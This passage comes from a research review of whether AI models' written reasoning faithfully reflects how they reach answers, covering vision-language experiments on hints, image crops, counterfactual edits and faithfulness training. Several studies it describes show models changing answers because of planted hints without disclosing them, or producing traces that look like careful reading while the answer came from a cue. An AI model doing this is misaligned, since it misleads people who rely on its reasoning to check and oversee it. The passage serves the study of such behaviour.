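Balasubramanian and colleagues also found traces, which they call inconsistent, that reason correctly towards one answer and then give the other. In one, the model wrote that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. This resembles the invented umbrella case, in which the model works out 20 and answers 25.

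Inconsistent traces were more common when the cue favoured the wrong answer. In models trained by reinforcement learning, the sudden change of direction often came with an explanation, such as an instruction to follow the hint. Other models more often changed direction without mentioning the cue.

The researchers propose using inconsistency as a warning sign when a trace doesn't disclose what influenced it. The warning is most needed for visual cues, which models seldom mention, but it would work best for text cues because visual cues produced fewer inconsistent traces.

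Some inconsistent traces may come from simple slips, because GPT-4.1 was instructed to count an answer as inconsistent if its letter didn't match the option the model had described. LLaVA-CoT's published counting example also contradicts itself, even though it had no planted cue. An inconsistent trace is good evidence that the written argument didn't determine the answer, but it doesn't show what did.

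### Removing the trace or cutting it short

Sánchez Villegas and colleagues tested how much the answer depends on having a trace at all. They had 18 models from the Qwen and InternVL families reason in up to five steps and measured the probability of each answer after every step. In most models, one answer became the most probable early on, and later steps mainly raised its probability.

The pattern remained without the five-step limit. At least half of InternVL3.5-8B's correct answers were settled before the first step, even in its thinking mode. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a version trained to reason at length, took a median of six steps.

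An early answer doesn't prove that the trace is unfaithful, because on an easy question a model may reach the answer at once and then correctly write down why. On ScienceQA, accuracy was high after the first steps and hardly rose after that. On MathVerse's mathematics diagrams, the models trained to reason improved steadily as they kept more of the trace.

The researchers also compared answers before and after reasoning. These are the counts for the two 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL on 436 MathVerse problems. In the image-only version of the problems, the whole problem appears inside the picture.

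| Model and problem version | Right before reasoning | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, full text | 272 | 338 | 96 | 30 |
| Thinking, full text | 127 | 307 | 185 | 5 |
| Instruct, image only | 153 | 252 | 146 | 47 |
| Thinking, image only | 108 | 254 | 162 | 16 |

Written reasoning helped in every row. With the full text, the thinking model corrected 185 wrong answers and overturned only 5 right ones. However, its starting accuracy was 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The model had learned to reason before answering, so many of the wrong answers it corrected may have been forced guesses. The instruct model finished with more right answers.

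These counts support a common reply to the evidence on unfaithfulness, that a trace can improve an answer without explaining it accurately. In an extreme case, Valmeekam and colleagues' student models wrote out a search of the wrong maze and then gave the right path. This is a problem for anyone who reads the trace to check the answer, though it may not matter to someone who wants only the answer.

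### Changing the words, the crops or the picture

Some newer models can zoom in on parts of an image as they reason, which lets researchers alter the text and the visual evidence separately. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* did this with two such models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner. In one condition, GPT-4o inserted mistakes into the written steps. In the other, each enlarged crop was replaced with a randomly chosen wrong region.

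On V\* Bench, a set of 191 questions about small details, the textual mistakes lowered DeepEyes's accuracy by 13.1 points, while the wrong crops lowered it by 1.05 points, or two questions. Pixel-Reasoner lost 8.2 and 1.6 points, respectively. The researchers conclude that the models largely ignore the visual evidence in their traces.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found further signs of this in *From Illusion to Intention*. DeepEyes answered 89.1% of the questions in the same benchmark correctly, but only 57% of its zoom-ins were accurate.

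However, a mistake in the text is more severe than a wrong crop, because it can introduce a false fact, while a wrong crop may only leave out a useful one. The models also had the original picture, so they could have ignored a bad crop and read the detail from there. The experiment is good evidence that the crops contributed little, but it doesn't show that the models ignored the image.

A stricter test would keep the trace and swap the whole picture. Suppose the trace reads 45 and 25 from the umbrella chart, but the new chart shows bars at 50 and 25. A model that answers 20 is relying on the trace, and one that answers 25 is using the new picture. A picture with no readable bars would show whether the trace alone is enough.

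*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) changed the picture but had the model write a new explanation each time. The test works as follows:

1. An image editor removes one object from the picture.
2. The model answers the same question about both pictures and explains each answer.
3. The researchers measure how far the answer probabilities moved.
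4. A language model checks whether either explanation mentions the object.

If p_k and p′_k are the probabilities of answer k for the original and edited pictures, the shift is

$$d = \frac{1}{2} \sum_k |p_k - p'_k|$$

If the probabilities of three answers change from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the shift is 0.3. Faithful explanations should mention an object more often when removing it causes a large shift. The researchers measured this as a correlation.

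| Dataset | Explanation after the answer | Reasoning before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA | 0.303 | 0.200 |
| SNLI-VE (whether a picture supports a statement) | 0.264 | 0.129 |

These figures are averages over eight open models, and explaining after answering gave the higher correlation for every model on both datasets. This raises doubts about LLaVA-CoT's design, which puts reasoning first partly to keep the model from justifying an answer it has already chosen.

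The correlation could be lower for reasoning that comes first, even if that reasoning does drive the answer, because a model that hasn't yet chosen an answer may describe everything in the scene, including objects that turn out not to matter. LLaVA-CoT's captions would have the same problem.

The other is noise. In a control with Qwen3.5-9B on SNLI-VE, the editor redrew the picture without removing anything. When the model reasoned first, this caused an average shift of 0.079, more than half of the 0.138 caused by removing an object. When it answered first, redrawing caused a shift of 0.035 and removal 0.096. Answers that follow a newly written trace vary more for reasons unrelated to the object, which makes any real link harder to detect.

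### Measures of grounding under the same name

Some tests of "faithfulness" for images measure whether the reasoning is grounded in the image, rather than whether it drives the answer. *Faithful-First Reasoning, Planning, and Acting for Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls this grounding "perceptual faithfulness" and distinguishes it from "behavioural faithfulness", which concerns how the model reached its answer. In one example, a model wrongly describes a bicycle as yellow, probably because there is a yellow bus nearby, and then answers "yellow", which follows from the false step.

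Li and colleagues measured only perceptual faithfulness. A procedure that checked each object before accepting a step raised a Qwen model's average score from 48.2% to 58.9%. They expect good grounding to lead to behavioural faithfulness, but they didn't test this.

In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) built 3,000 pairs of pictures with small differences, such as a changed colour or a missing object. They asked models whether the two pictures were the same and, in a separate question, whether they were different. GPT-4o contradicted itself on 5.0% of easy pairs and 22.8% of hard ones, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate fell from 23.0% on easy pairs to 12.2% on hard ones. A contradiction shows that a model's judgement is unstable, but the reasoning written for each question could still have determined the answer to that question.

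GLM-4.5V detected that something had changed in 92.5% of pairs with several differences, but its reasoning scored 58.3% on how well it matched the actual differences. Lv and colleagues describe this as "seeing but lying". A simpler explanation is that noticing some difference is easier than describing all of them correctly. Neither score measures whether the reasoning affected the answer.

### Training for faithfulness

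Faithfulness may improve if training rewards it directly. Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried this on text in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*. They cut off a model's reasoning trace after 25%, 50% or 75% of its lines, and three other models continued from there. The original model earned a higher reward when more of these models reached the same answer as it did, whether or not that answer was right.

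With this reward alone, the rate at which Qwen3-14B acknowledged hints that had changed its answer rose by 4.1 percentage points, but its accuracy fell by 3.2 points. Rewarding the acknowledgement itself changed both more, raising acknowledgement by about 12.6 points and lowering accuracy by about 4.9, averaged over the four benchmarks.

The researchers reduced the conflict by training a small add-on to predict only the final answers. The combined method raised acknowledgement by 2.5 points and accuracy by 1.8, so at least a modest improvement in acknowledgement is possible without losing accuracy. But a trace that other models can follow may not be the one the original model used.

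Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained a model by rewarding reasoning traces that helped a second model predict its answers to changed versions of a question. If a trace left out the influence of a cue, the model rewrote it to mention the cue and was then trained on the new version. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, this raised a score for detecting the influence of planted cues by 35 points, but accuracy at predicting the model's answers after more general changes to the question rose by only 2 points. The improvement also didn't extend to cues that counted against an answer.

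Much of this training was itself imitation, which suggests that imitation can teach a model to disclose cues if the target text discloses them. Common methods for writing traces instead produce text that leaves cues out. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, removed traces that mentioned the answer the teacher had been given.

Two projects applied related ideas to images. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* trained a model with a reward for producing small crops from which another model could work out the correct answer. The trained model's accuracy stayed competitive, and replacing its crops with wrong ones lowered its score on V\* Bench by 3.7 points, compared with 1.6 for Pixel-Reasoner. Wang and colleagues rewarded zooming in on the right region, and their model scored 90.1% on the same benchmark, slightly above DeepEyes. Their reward improves grounding, but a model could zoom in on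 the right region and still base its answer on something else.

### Reinforcement learning is no guarantee

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open models on 498 text-only multiple-choice questions with misleading or improper hints. All 12 had been trained with some form of reinforcement learning, but they differed widely in how often their reasoning traces acknowledged a hint that had changed their answer. The share ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

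The results also depend on how the traces are scored. On the same 10,276 cases, three ways of classifying the traces gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final replies. Balasubramanian and colleagues had to rely on a summary of o4-mini's reasoning and on what Gemini wrote in its replies, so their rates for those models may be too low.

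A trace can mention a hint and still mislead a reader about whether the answer came from the image. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues added false hints to image-only MathVerse problems and had another model judge the traces. When they told the judge that there might be a hint, it could often detect the hint's influence on the reasoning-trained models. It did worse when they asked only whether the answer had come from the text or the image, because the long traces made a conclusion taken from the hint look like careful reading of the diagram. The shorter traces of instruction-tuned models mentioned the hint less openly, but their contradictions with the image were easier to see.
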